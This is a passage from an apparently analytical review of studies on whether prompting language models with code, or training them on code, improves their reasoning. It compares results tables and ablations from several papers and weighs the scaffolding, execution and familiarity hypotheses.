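| Mixtral | 48.2 → 44.7 | 53.8 → 59.1 | 56.4 → 53.3 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 30.2 → 44.7 |
| Mistral | 35.7 → 33.3 | 43.6 → 49.9 | 47.4 → 53.8 | 48.8 → 51.3 | 47.9 → 48.8 |

Code did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The average gain was 8.4 points for GPT-3.5, 4.2 for Mixtral and 2.7 for Mistral.

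Nearly all of the gain from code comes from BoardgameQA. Averaged over the three models, code raised scores by 8.6 points on BoardgameQA and 1.2 on ShARC, and lowered them by 1.3 on ConditionalQA. Puerto and colleagues think code helps most on the tasks that need the most reasoning, and the two-step and three-step versions of BoardgameQA do contain the highest share of conditions.

However, the prompts also differ between datasets. On ConditionalQA, the model reads code but reasons in sentences, and on ShARC it answers immediately. BoardgameQA is the only dataset where the worked examples also put the reasoning into code. The large gains therefore came when both the question and the reasoning were converted to code, while converting the question alone achieved little. This makes the BoardgameQA result more relevant to the scaffolding hypothesis, but harder to interpret.

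The BoardgameQA code prompt also includes an instruction to use a rule if and only if its condition is known to hold. The plain-text prompt lacks this instruction, which could help even without the code.

Some of the gain may also have come from the models answering "not enough information" less often. With plain-text prompts, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral gave that answer too often on BoardgameQA and ShARC. Their plain-text scores on the three-step questions are below 33, roughly the score for random guessing among three equally common answers. Puerto and colleagues suggest that code helped by pointing to the variable that answers the question and telling the model to keep track of it, but a plain-text prompt could also do this.

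### Simpler sentences as a control

Translating a rule into code also simplifies it. One BoardgameQA rule begins with a warning to "be careful" and ends with a remark that the outcome may or may not be a problem. The code version omits both phrases, which don't affect the logic. Puerto and colleagues therefore tested whether simpler sentences would work as well as code.

In one control, they kept the original text and added short atomic statements, each stating one fact. In another, they translated the code back into sentences, so the rule above became a plain "if ... then" sentence. They also tried code with meaningless names, code taken from a different question, and code without the comments that hold the original text. They ran each test once, using GPT-3.5 on a separate set of development questions. The table shows how many points each version scored below the normal code prompt. I added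 the plain-text column from their averages over two runs on the same questions.

| Dataset | Plain text | Atomic statements | Code turned back into sentences | Meaningless names | Code from another question | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 14.0 (yes/no questions only) |
| BoardgameQA, one step | 15.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| BoardgameQA, two steps | 22.1 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
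| BoardgameQA, three steps | 16.1 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 5.2 |

Every control did worse than code, and Puerto and colleagues conclude that specific features of code syntax contribute directly to the gain. The results support a small contribution. On BoardgameQA, sentences made from the code kept about 14 of the 15 points that code gained over plain text on one-step questions, 17 of 22 on two-step questions and 12 of 16 on three-step questions. Most of the gain for GPT-3.5 therefore came from stating the conditions clearly, which sentences can do too. This supports the weak claim much more than the strong one.

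These shares are rough. The two plain-text runs differed widely on the two-step and three-step questions, with standard deviations of 10 and 13 points, because the worked examples were chosen at random. The one-step result is steadier. The remaining difference between code and simplified sentences, 1.4 to 5.4 points, is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between two runs of the code prompt.

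Smaller models relied more on the syntax. In the four comparisons where code had beaten plain text for Mixtral or Mistral, the simplified sentences kept about 40% to 67% of the gain. On one-step questions, where code hadn't helped Mixtral, both kinds of simplified text did slightly better than code.

The atomic statements are a weaker control. Puerto and colleagues produced them with a procedure designed for texts like Wikipedia articles, but facts in BoardgameQA are already short, and splitting them further can make it hard to tell who did what. They didn't split the rules, because doing so made the results even worse. The poor score on three-step questions is therefore probably a result of bad simplification and doesn't show that simplification fails in general.

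The random code is the most puzzling case, because GPT-3.5 scored 6 to 13 points higher with it on BoardgameQA than with plain text, even though the code had nothing to do with the question. Puerto and colleagues suggest that the model ignored the irrelevant code and read the comments, but that would only explain a score equal to that of plain text, not a higher one. The extra instruction or the code-like worked examples may have helped, or the mere presence of code may have made the model reason more carefully. Mixtral and Mistral usually did worse with irrelevant code than with plain text, so whatever helped GPT-3.5 doesn't help models generally.

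Extra computation can't explain why code beat the simplified sentences, since producing those sentences took at least as many calls to the model. It could explain part of the difference between either version and plain text, which took a single call. On ConditionalQA, a question cost about four cents with code and one cent without.

More worked examples can also provide some of the benefit of code. For GPT-3.5, the advantage of code was largest with one example per type of answer and shrank as Puerto and colleagues added more, although code with one example still beat plain text with three. For Mixtral on one-step questions, a second example raised the plain-text score from 57.1 to 65.5, above the best code score of 61.9.

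### Keeping track of the facts

Puerto and colleagues think code works because it helps a model remember the state of each fact. Programs often refer to variables from many lines earlier, so a model trained on code may have learned to look further back. To test this, they stopped GPT-3.5 after each line of its reasoning and asked whether particular facts from the question were true. On questions it went on to answer correctly, it got 39% to 71% of these checks wrong with plain text, compared with 4% to 15% with code.

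The difference is large, but the check has problems. If a model is wrong about 71% of the facts and still answers correctly, either it didn't need most of those facts or it knew them and misunderstood the check. Code also lists facts in lines that end in `= True`, which makes them easy to look up whether or not the model is using them. With Mixtral, code led to more errors on the check than plain text did for two-step and three-step questions, although it raised Mixtral's scores on both. Puerto and colleagues regard the check as unreliable for weaker models. Better tracking of facts is therefore a plausible explanation for GPT-3.5's better answers, but they haven't shown that it caused them.

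### Letters and coins

In *Code Prompting*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept the question in ordinary sentences and put the reasoning into code, so their experiment tests the scaffolding hypothesis more directly. They asked GPT-3.5 to write a program for a type of problem, then gave it the program with a specific question. Either the model followed the program itself or Python ran it.

They used two simple tasks. In one, the model joins the last letters of 4, 8 or 12 words, so that "fully, drug, gut, agreement" gives "ygtt". In the other, three to five people each either turn over a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to work out whether it is still heads up. The percentages of correct answers were:

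| Method | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words | 3 people | 4 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, no worked examples | 71.0 | 27.8 | 2.8 | 86.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 |
| Sentences, with worked examples | 94.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| Code, simulated by the model | 97.2 | 85.4 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 85.8 |
| Code, run by Python | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

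With 12 words, code raised accuracy from 2.8% to 75.6% without an interpreter, and running the code in Python added another 24 percentage points. Among the prompts without worked examples, most of the improvement came before Python ran the program, and the execution hypothesis can't explain that part.

The outputs suggest why code helped. When GPT-3.5 reasoned in sentences, it listed all the last letters and then joined them all at once, often losing a letter. The program has a loop that adds one letter at a time, so a model following it writes "y", "yg", "ygt" and "ygtt". Each step is equally easy however long the list is. Hu and colleagues call this "task reduction", and it is a clear example of what the scaffolding hypothesis predicts.

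But the model could write the same sequence in sentences, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. Their worked examples in sentences joined all the letters at once. They also told the model to "print all the intermediate variables" when it followed the program, but gave no matching instruction for reasoning in sentences. The result could therefore come from the loop, from this instruction or from both. It shows that smaller steps with written results help a great deal and that asking for a program is one way to get them, but not that the same steps work better in code.

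On the coin task, GPT-3.5 without examples sometimes took "flip" to mean tossing the coin, and replied that nobody could know how it landed. Code avoids this ambiguity with a line such as `heads_up = not heads_up`. But eight worked examples written in sentences raised accuracy to at least 99%, well above simulated code. The examples also showed a better plan than the code's: count the flips and check whether the number is even.

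Hu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 simulate running its own programs on arithmetic word problems, using worked examples that wrote out each result, such as 23 − 15 = 8. It scored 77.6% on GSM8K, compared with 82.1% when it reasoned in sentences and 80.6% when Python ran the code. Codex did far worse in the PAL experiment, where the examples contained no intermediate results. GPT-3.5 was a newer model, so the examples don't explain the whole difference. Still, its score shows that writing code doesn't prevent a model from finishing a calculation.

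### Pseudocode for a whole type of problem

A program for joining letters works for any list of words. *Language Models as Compilers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, Think-and-Execute, on this kind of reuse. A model looks at a few questions of one type, describes their common logic in sentences and turns the description into pseudocode, which resembles a program but doesn't have to follow the rules of any programming language. A model then adapts the pseudocode to each question and simulates running it.

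The method beat both natural-language chain-of-thought and program-of-thought across seven tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including following directions and working out who is lying. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, it averaged 60.4%, compared with 55.7% for pseudocode that people had written for the same tasks.

Chae and colleagues also had a model write the general plan in sentences instead of pseudocode, and pseudocode did better. Both versions planned once for the whole task and then applied the plan to each question, so neither reusing a plan nor adding a planning step explains the difference. This is some of the most direct support for the strong claim, because a plan in sentences is the right comparison for a plan in code.

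But their ablations suggest a narrower explanation. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed comments and meaningful names from the pseudocode, especially on questions about when a person could have gone somewhere, the task on which simulated code had its largest advantage in *Chain of Code*. Chae and colleagues also found that `print()` statements, which make the model write out intermediate results, were crucial. These statements are a standard way to request results at each step in pseudocode, but a general plan written in sentences may not include such requests. A fairer test would add them.

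Chae and colleagues also think the benefit may depend on a model's knowledge of code. Earlier work on commonsense questions also suggests this. Puerto and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Madaan and colleagues that found models trained on code produced better graphs of connected commonsense concepts than models trained on text. They also cite work on explanations and "what if" questions that found code prompts helped a model trained mainly on code but had mixed effects on a model trained mainly on text. In Puerto and colleagues' own tests, Llama 2, which had no particular training in code, did worse with code prompts on all four sets of questions. These results fit the familiarity hypothesis better than the idea that code form helps any model.

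All these experiments used models from 2022 to 2024 and prompts that researchers designed for particular tasks. Later work tried to make such plans more general. Wen, Guan and colleagues, for instance, developed CodePlan, in which models generate and follow their own plans in pseudocode.

### Does less formal code work better?

If the syntax of code were the useful part, replacing exact code with looser pseudocode should make a model less accurate. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, provide a test of this, although their tasks do involve calculation. A model reads a description of a programming problem and a particular input, and has to predict what a correct program would return. GPT-4 Turbo made several predictions for each of 442 problems, and the most common one counted as its answer:

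| What the prediction relied on | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No program | 74.2 |
| Code, simulated by the model | 72.2 |
| Pseudocode, simulated by the model | 74.1 |
| Code, run by Python | 75.5 |
| Code and pseudocode, both simulated | 73.6 |
| Code run by Python and code simulated by the model | 77.4 |
| Code run by Python and pseudocode simulated by the model | 80.8 |

The exact syntax of code was no improvement on pseudocode. Simulating pseudocode beat simulating code by 1.9 points, or about eight problems, which could easily be chance. Neither did better than predicting the output without a program, so program form gave no measurable benefit by itself.

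The combination in the last row did help. Its extra model calls don't explain the gain on their own, because simulating both code and pseudocode also took extra calls and scored only 73.6%. Python and the simulating model seem to make different mistakes. In one problem, the pseudocode only implied that some positions had to be sorted before the next step. The generated program didn't sort them and gave a wrong answer, while the model simulating the pseudocode inferred the missing step. Vague instructions can be an advantage when the reader can fill the gaps. This fits poorly with the scaffolding hypothesis, which attributes the benefit to making every step explicit.

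Han and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in the pseudocode for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it either to simulate every step or to give a condensed account in three steps:

| Pseudocode | Every step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Medium | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| Abstract | 25.1 | 35.0 |

Abstract pseudocode had both the best and the worst score in the table, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that more abstract pseudocode consistently beats detailed pseudocode. It worked well when the model could also summarise the execution, and badly when the model had to go through steps that the pseudocode hadn't spelled out. At least for this model, the right amount of structure apparently depends on how it has to be used.

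### A program that asks the questions

A program can also organise a model's work from outside. Biswas, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models*, gave six small models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, physics and general science. A larger model wrote a Python program for each question. The program sent the small model several narrower questions, extracted the answer letter from each reply and often used another call to settle disagreements. For a question about where fog is likely, one program gave the small model an explanation of how fog forms and had it compare the places by moisture, cooling and wind.

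Average accuracy rose from 38.1% to 66.2%, excluding cases where a small model had answered no questions correctly on its own. Among cases where it had answered more than 30% correctly, the gain was 14.1 points. The smaller figure is more informative because some of the larger gains started from implausibly low scores. Llama 3.2 11B, for instance, rose from 1.2% to 84.6% on medical questions. Random guessing would score far higher than 1.2%, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in a form the software could read.

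Even the 14-point gain is weak evidence that code form helps. The small model answered about seven prompts per question instead of one and used 7.4 times as many tokens. The baseline was an immediate answer, so any kind of written reasoning might have helped. The prompts also contained knowledge from the larger model, whose own answers were right 81.6% of the time, though the small model never saw those answers.

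Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes, and they list the comparisons needed to do so. One would give the small model the same number of attempts without a program, and another would let it reason in sentences. A third would send it a series of prompts without Python to organise them, which would directly test whether the program adds anything beyond the prompts themselves.

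## Whether training on code explains the effect

According to the familiarity hypothesis, program-based prompts help language models because the models were trained on code. Llama 2's poor results with code prompts fit this hypothesis. If it is right, models that are better at coding should also benefit more from these prompts.

### Good and bad programmers

Gao and colleagues tested this fairly directly by trying PAL on three of OpenAI's text-davinci models, which they describe as trained mainly for natural language. Chen and colleagues compared several models too, but reported scores for both sentences and programs for only some of them. The available pairs for GSM8K, in per cent of problems solved, are:

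| Model | Tested by | Sentences | Program run by Python | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Gao and colleagues | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | Gao and colleagues | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | Chen and colleagues | 46.9 | 60.4 | +13.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | Gao and colleagues | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |
| Codex | Gao and colleagues | 65.6 | 72.0 | +6.4 |
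| Codex | Chen and colleagues | 63.1 | 71.6 | +8.5 |
| GPT-4 | Chen and colleagues | 92.0 | 97.2 | +5.2 |

The weakest model did much better with sentences, but every later model did better with programs. Gao and colleagues conclude that PAL works for any model with high enough "code modeling ability", though they don't measure that ability separately.

Above that threshold, the benefit doesn't grow with coding skill. Codex specialised in code, yet it gained less than text-davinci-002 in both groups' experiments. Text-davinci-003 also gained less than text-davinci-002. Better models have less room to improve, but the benefit still doesn't rise steadily after adjusting for this. The net gain, as a share of the problems each model got wrong when reasoning in sentences, was 36% for text-davinci-002 in Gao and colleagues' test, 13% for text-davinci-003 and 65% for GPT-4.

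Gao and colleagues also tried two weaker code models, code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-001. Both solved fewer problems than the main version of Codex, but prompting them with programs instead of sentences improved their results by about the same proportion. So the benefit didn't depend on a model being excellent at writing code.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training on code because the models differ in too many other ways. Text-davinci-002 isn't even a clear example of a model without that training, since Chen and colleagues think it wrote worse programs than Codex mainly because later training on text instructions had weakened its coding.

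Chen and colleagues also tested smaller open models, which did badly. The multi-language version of CodeGen, a code model with 16 billion parameters, solved 8.2% of GSM8K problems and 29.2% of the easier SVAMP problems. The version with extra Python training solved 12.7% and 41.1%, so more Python training went with better programs. But XGen, a general-purpose model less than half the size, did nearly as well as the Python version, with 11.0% and 40.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that all these models were too small and had too little training. They don't report scores for the same models reasoning in sentences, so the comparison can't show whether extra Python training made programs more useful relative to sentences.

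### Bad plans or bad code

The result for text-davinci-001 fits the familiarity hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that a model that is bad at programming writes programs that fail. A missing bracket or an undefined name makes a Python program fail, however good the plan behind it. A badly phrased English sentence does much less harm, because the model can still read it and continue.

If text-davinci-001 planned equally well in sentences and programs, and made no arithmetic mistakes in sentences, about 26.5% of its plans would be sound. Coding errors in two-thirds of those plans would lower its score with programs to 8.6%. That error rate is plausible for a model that had seen little code. On this account, practice at coding reduces these errors, but the benefit of programs has another source, such as the interpreter.

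Correcting the coding errors in a weak model's programs without changing their plans could distinguish the two accounts. If the corrected programs did as well as reasoning written in sentences, the model's problem was coding. If they still did worse, the unfamiliar notation had probably harmed its planning. Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the programs failed to run, though that count would have been a useful first step.

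The gain from using programs instead of sentences shrank between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and better arithmetic, rather than familiarity, could also explain this. The score for sentences rose by 18.4 points and the score for programs by only 4.0. If the newer model was better at arithmetic, that would have raised its score for sentences but not for programs, because Python was already doing the calculations.

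### Does code in the training data improve other reasoning?

A broader version of the familiarity hypothesis says that code teaches a model to reason in an orderly way, and that the model can then do so in any format. Researchers have tested this by pretraining models with different amounts of code. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text.)

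Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models for *To Code, or Not to Code?*, mostly comparing models with 470 million parameters. One model was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion tokens of mostly text. On 11 tests of reasoning in natural language, the model that started with code had a relative gain of 8.8% over the text-only model. A model trained on equal amounts of code and text throughout had a gain of 3.2%. The models ranked similarly at 2.8 billion parameters.

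*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* supports this view, finding that pretraining on a mixture of code and text improved logical, scientific, analogical and legal reasoning.

Other results depend more on the task. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that more code helped with arithmetic and tasks with formally structured output, but could harm performance on purely linguistic tasks and factual knowledge. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. For models with a billion parameters, scores on two tests of physical common sense fell as the share of code rose (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), while scores on a test of social reasoning tended to rise (0.51). These correlations are rough because they rest on only three levels of code, but the physical results make sense, since programs seldom describe how physical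 objects behave.

Another difficulty is that what researchers count as code can include markup. About one-fifth of the code that Aryabumi and colleagues used in the first stage of training their best model was in markup formats such as Markdown, CSS and HTML. An HTML page can be mostly ordinary prose with formatting marks, so a benefit from such data may have little to do with programs.

### Separating programs from the text around them

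Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to remove this ambiguity. They divided about 10 trillion tokens of training data into seven categories. "Code" contained only standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. "Code-NL" contained code mixed with natural language, such as a worked problem in numerical computing. They then trained models with and without "Code", keeping "Code-NL" in both cases.

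Training on pure code greatly improved the model's programming but lowered its scores on mathematical tests by an average of 14.4% in relative terms. The effect was negligible on GSM8K (+0.4%) but large on MATH, a set of competition problems (−22.6%), and on the harder OlympiadBench (−47.2%).

The last figure doesn't hold up in the smaller models that Zhao and colleagues trained as a check. Two of these were ordinary "dense" models, and two were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The percentages of problems solved were:

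| Model | MATH500, with code | MATH500, without | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |

In all four models, training on code lowered the score on MATH500, a selection of problems from MATH, but raised the score on OlympiadBench. Averaged over all the mathematical tests listed for it, each model lost only 1 to 2 points. The evidence that pure code harms performance on difficult mathematics is therefore mixed, but the results show no sign of the broad improvement that earlier studies reported.

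The word "harm" is also misleading, given the experiment's design. Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, so when they removed code, they added more of everything else, including mathematics. They acknowledge that the experiment compares code with whatever replaces it. A model might well learn more mathematics from extra mathematics than from code, even if code teaches some reasoning.

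Results can also depend on how the effect is measured. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) describes an experiment that removed one dataset at a time from the training of small models. Code data helped with mathematics more than mathematical web pages helped with code, but the experiment measured how well the models predicted the text of sample solutions, not how many problems they solved.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from mixed data like Code-NL. This is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues never removed Code-NL, so they haven't shown that it was responsible.

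Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then used it to find mathematical documents that looked like code. The documents it selected had far more indented lines, more symbols and more steps. They call these documents "cognitive scaffolds", using the term for training data rather than a way of prompting. When these documents replaced some of the other mathematical data, mathematics scores rose by an average of 17.6% in relative terms. Scores rose by 23.2% on MATH but fell by 6.3% on GSM8K.

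Training on text that isn't code may teach models some of what people hoped they would learn from code. But the chosen documents were about five times as long as those in the MATH collection, so the improvement could come from their orderly layout or from their longer, fuller solutions.

### Explaining what a program does

In *CODEI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) still used programs as training material but changed the task. They collected about 450,000 Python functions, ran each on several inputs, and trained models to reason in ordinary sentences to predict either the output from the input or an input that would give a certain output. For a function that finds the fewest coins needed to make 25 from coins worth 1, 4 and 7, the training example works through the possible combinations and arrives at four coins.

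The models afterwards had general training in following instructions and took 14 tests. The average scores were:

| First stage of training | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 49.3 |
| Python files | 54.8 | 49.0 |
| Mathematical solutions | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Predicting inputs and outputs in sentences | 57.2 | 51.2 |

Training on more Python files didn't help either model, even the one that wasn't a coding specialist, but training on explanations of what programs do helped both. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' view that code needs text around it to improve reasoning.

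Part of the gain came from practising the task itself, because three of the 14 tests also involve predicting inputs or outputs. Without those three, the average gain was about 2.1 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the explanations, so the smaller models may have learned from its style of reasoning as well as from the programs. About half of its first answers were wrong, but Li and colleagues kept them in the training data because leaving them out gave worse results.

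Structure can also carry over from data that contains no programs. Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, first trained small models briefly on abstract data generated by algorithms, using as little as 1% of the training tokens. This raised scores by up to 3.9 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to find one fact in order to look up the next. The benefit appeared for chains of dependent steps, but not consistently for questions that compare or combine separate facts. The same data had no benefit when used after pretraining.

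This is hard to explain by familiarity with code in particular. It fits the more general idea that early training on sequences of dependent steps, including those in code, helps a model follow such sequences later.

### Damaging the code on purpose

If models learn structure from code, damaging the structure of the training examples should remove the benefit. Waheed, Wu and colleagues tested this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), running 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments covered a short period of further training after pretraining.

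One study compared training on two sets of 120,000 instructions with responses, one in natural language and the other in code across ten programming languages. Across 14 starting models, either the code set or an equal mixture of the two gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. The 64% is less impressive than it sounds, because there were four options, including no further training, and two of them would produce the best result half the time by chance. The two sets also contained different questions, so their topics may have mattered as much as their form.

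The altered versions of the code are more informative because they all started from the same examples. To change the wording, Waheed and colleagues renamed variables to `var_1` and `var_2`, swapped keywords for nonsense or foreign words, and deleted or shuffled comments. Their structural changes included removing every space and line break and turning the code into pseudocode or a flowchart.

Nearly all the changes to the code lowered scores. Structural changes lowered them more than changes to wording did, especially on mathematics and code tasks, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the structure of code matters more than its wording.

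The two groups of changes don't separate structure from wording very cleanly, though. Removing every space turns `return total` into `returntotal`, which damages the words as well. Pseudocode and flowcharts also count as structural damage, but in another of the study's analyses they often did as well as real code or better, except when the task was to write code. The harm from structural changes must therefore have come largely from the other changes in that group.

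Another altered version is more relevant to the strong claim that steps in code work better than the same steps in sentences. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each program as a numbered list of plain-English instructions, keeping the logic and the order. Training on these lists generally gave the worst results of the formats compared. Pseudocode, which has the same steps in a more code-like layout, did better. This is some of the best evidence that code-like form is itself useful, at least as training material. It would be stronger if someone had checked how much detail the rewriting lost.

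Waheed and colleagues also translated the programs into an imaginary language with invented words for every keyword and name. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, code in this unfamiliar notation should lose its benefit. The published summary combines this version with others, such as code without comments. Results for the group were often close to those for ordinary code, except on code generation. This is evidence against the strictest form of the hypothesis, but the models had seen plenty of real code in pretraining and may have recognised its patterns despite the invented words.

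### How complicated should the programs be?

The kind of program may matter as well as the amount. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, proposed a score for the complexity of a program and used it to choose training examples. It multiplies a structural part S by a logical part L:

score = S × L

S = σ(average of the standardised node count, number of node types and depth)

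L = σ(D × V)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The three quantities in S describe the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its expressions fit inside one another. Bi and colleagues standardise each quantity against the rest of the dataset, so a program that is average in all three has S = 0.5. The two quantities in L are

D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)  and  V = E − N + 2.

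Here n₁ is the number of different operators, such as plus and minus, N₂ is the total number of operands (the names and values that operators act on), and n₂ is the number of different operands. E is the number of connections and N is the number of points in a diagram of the possible routes through the program. V is 1 for a program with no branches or loops, and each simple branch or loop adds 1.

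The five-line bakery program has three different operators, counting the equals sign, and 13 operands, nine of them different, so D = (3/2) × (13/9) ≈ 2.17. With V = 1, the logical part is σ(2.17) ≈ 0.90. With two branches and the same D, it would be σ(6.5) ≈ 0.998. As written, the formula gives almost every program a logical part between 0.9 and 1, so the score depends mainly on the syntax tree.

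Bi and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate about 61,000 math problems with solutions in code, and divided them into low, medium and high complexity. They trained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on 1,700 examples from each group. They then tested the models on GSM8K and three other sets of word problems, using Python to run the programs the models wrote. Medium complexity gave the best results, although the largest models did about equally well with all three groups. Bi and colleagues think models learn too little from simple programs and can't learn from very complicated ones.

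The complexity of the code is hard to separate from the kind of problem it solves. The low-complexity group consisted largely of flat textual descriptions with little programming, and the high-complexity group of very challenging mathematical problems. The tests were school word problems, which may have resembled the medium-complexity group most. Giving models simpler and more complicated solutions to the same problems would avoid this ambiguity.

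Bi and colleagues also replaced the medium group's code with solutions written in sentences, and the model trained on code did better on all four tests. But only the code had an interpreter to run it, which they give as one reason for the result.

### From training to prompting

The familiarity hypothesis is supposed to explain why a model reasons better when it writes a program than when it answers in sentences. None of these training studies measures that effect, because they compare models with different training rather than two ways of answering in one model. Code in the training data could improve a model's reasoning by 10 points whether it answers in sentences or programs, and writing a program would then be no more useful than before. Even if pure code does nothing for mathematics in general, programs could still help a model that knows how to write them.

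A proper test would compare models trained on a lot of code with models trained on little, and have each answer in both sentences and code, without an interpreter to run the code. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, code should have a larger advantage over sentences in the models trained on more code. This is difficult to test on ordinary models, because code typically makes up 10% to 30% of their pretraining data, according to Zhao and colleagues, and a model trained on none could hardly write a program.

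Zhao and colleagues' two models with 5 billion parameters would suit this test. The one trained without pure code still solved 25.0% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 48.8% for the one trained with it, so it could write simple programs. On GSM8K the two scored almost the same, at 63.1% and 64.6% respectively. If familiarity with code explains the effect, simulating programs should help the model trained with pure code noticeably more. If program form helps by itself, both models should improve on problems whose programs they can write.

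## Problems on which writing a program does not help or does harm

If writing a program improves planning, models should make fewer planning mistakes in programs than when they reason in sentences. Several studies have examined these mistakes, or the kinds of problems on which programs do not help.

### Right in sentences, wrong in code

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Humans Write Code?*, argue that programs introduce more reasoning errors than sentences do. They had models solve mathematical problems both ways, with Python running the programs, and counted the problems that a model got right in sentences but wrong with a program. They call such a case a code translation error. As a percentage of all problems, the errors included:

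| Model | GSM8K | NumGLUE | SimulEq | DeepMind | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.3 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.6 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| MAmmoTH-Coder 7B | 11.3 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| MAmmoTH-Coder 34B | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 6.4 |

The MAmmoTH models are open and were trained on solutions in both sentences and code. The rates are highest on NumGLUE, which includes many questions about what follows from a piece of text.

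In their examples, the program either uses the wrong formula or starts a variable at the wrong value, typically when that value has to be calculated. Bad syntax is rarely the problem on GSM8K and SVAMP, where nearly all the wrong programs ran. Most of the faulty programs in the three-route experiment also ran. Li and colleagues blame the training data. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion tokens of code and the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens of natural language, so the familiarity hypothesis here favors natural language over code.

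However, this count leaves out problems that a model got right only with a program, which we can estimate from the paper's other scores. On GSM8K, MAmmoTH-Coder 7B scored 44.5% when it reasoned in sentences and 58.9% when it wrote programs. If it solved 11.3% of the problems only in sentences, then it solved 33.2% both ways and 25.7% only with a program. Averaged over the five datasets, about 8% of problems were solved only in sentences and about 32% only with a program.

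Neither figure proves that the programs contained better or worse plans. Many of the problems in the larger figure may have involved arithmetic slips that Python avoided. As for the smaller figure, a model that solves the same problems twice in sentences will also get some of them right only the first time, and Li and colleagues don't report how often that happens. Their evidence shows that writing a program doesn't prevent many planning mistakes, but not whether it causes more of them.

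Their remedy is to have the model reason fully in sentences first and then turn that reasoning into a program. During part of the training, they also hid nearly all of the question while the model wrote the program, so that the program had to follow from the sentences. A last stage of training gave the highest reward when both versions were right. For the smaller MAmmoTH-Coder model, average accuracy on eight datasets rose as follows:

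| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Programs only, on the same problems | 60.3 |
| Sentences first, then a program | 63.0 |
| The same, with the question hidden | 66.0 |
| The same, with the reward stage | 66.3 |

Code translation errors fell from 8.3% to 4.0%. Extra length can't explain the benefit of writing sentences first, because replacing the added text with filler punctuation gave no gain on any of five datasets.

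This is some evidence against the strong claim that writing steps in code helps more than writing the same steps in sentences. If writing a program were the better way to plan, planning in sentences first should add little. But Li and colleagues didn't test a first draft in pseudocode, which might have helped as much.

### Wrong values and wrong logic

Chen and colleagues examined 198 program-of-thought failures on financial questions. In 47% of them only the values were wrong, in 33% only the calculation was wrong, and in 15% both were. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers that the scoring had rejected.

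Sixty-two percent of the failures involved a wrong value. A line such as `revenue_2019 = 4120` makes the quantity explicit, but the model still has to find the right cell in the table, and Python will run with any number. Chen and colleagues say this error is also common with natural-language chain-of-thought, but they give no count for it, so writing a program may have reduced these errors without eliminating them.

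Chen and colleagues found that programs improved accuracy on AQuA algebra questions involving equations and iteration, but not on those involving arithmetic, probability or geometry. They conclude that programs are more effective on harder problems. Another reading is that programs are more effective when Python can do more of the work. Python can solve an equation with a library or repeat a step 50 times, but the hard part of a geometry or probability question is often deciding what to calculate. If writing a program helped with that decision, accuracy should have risen on those questions too.

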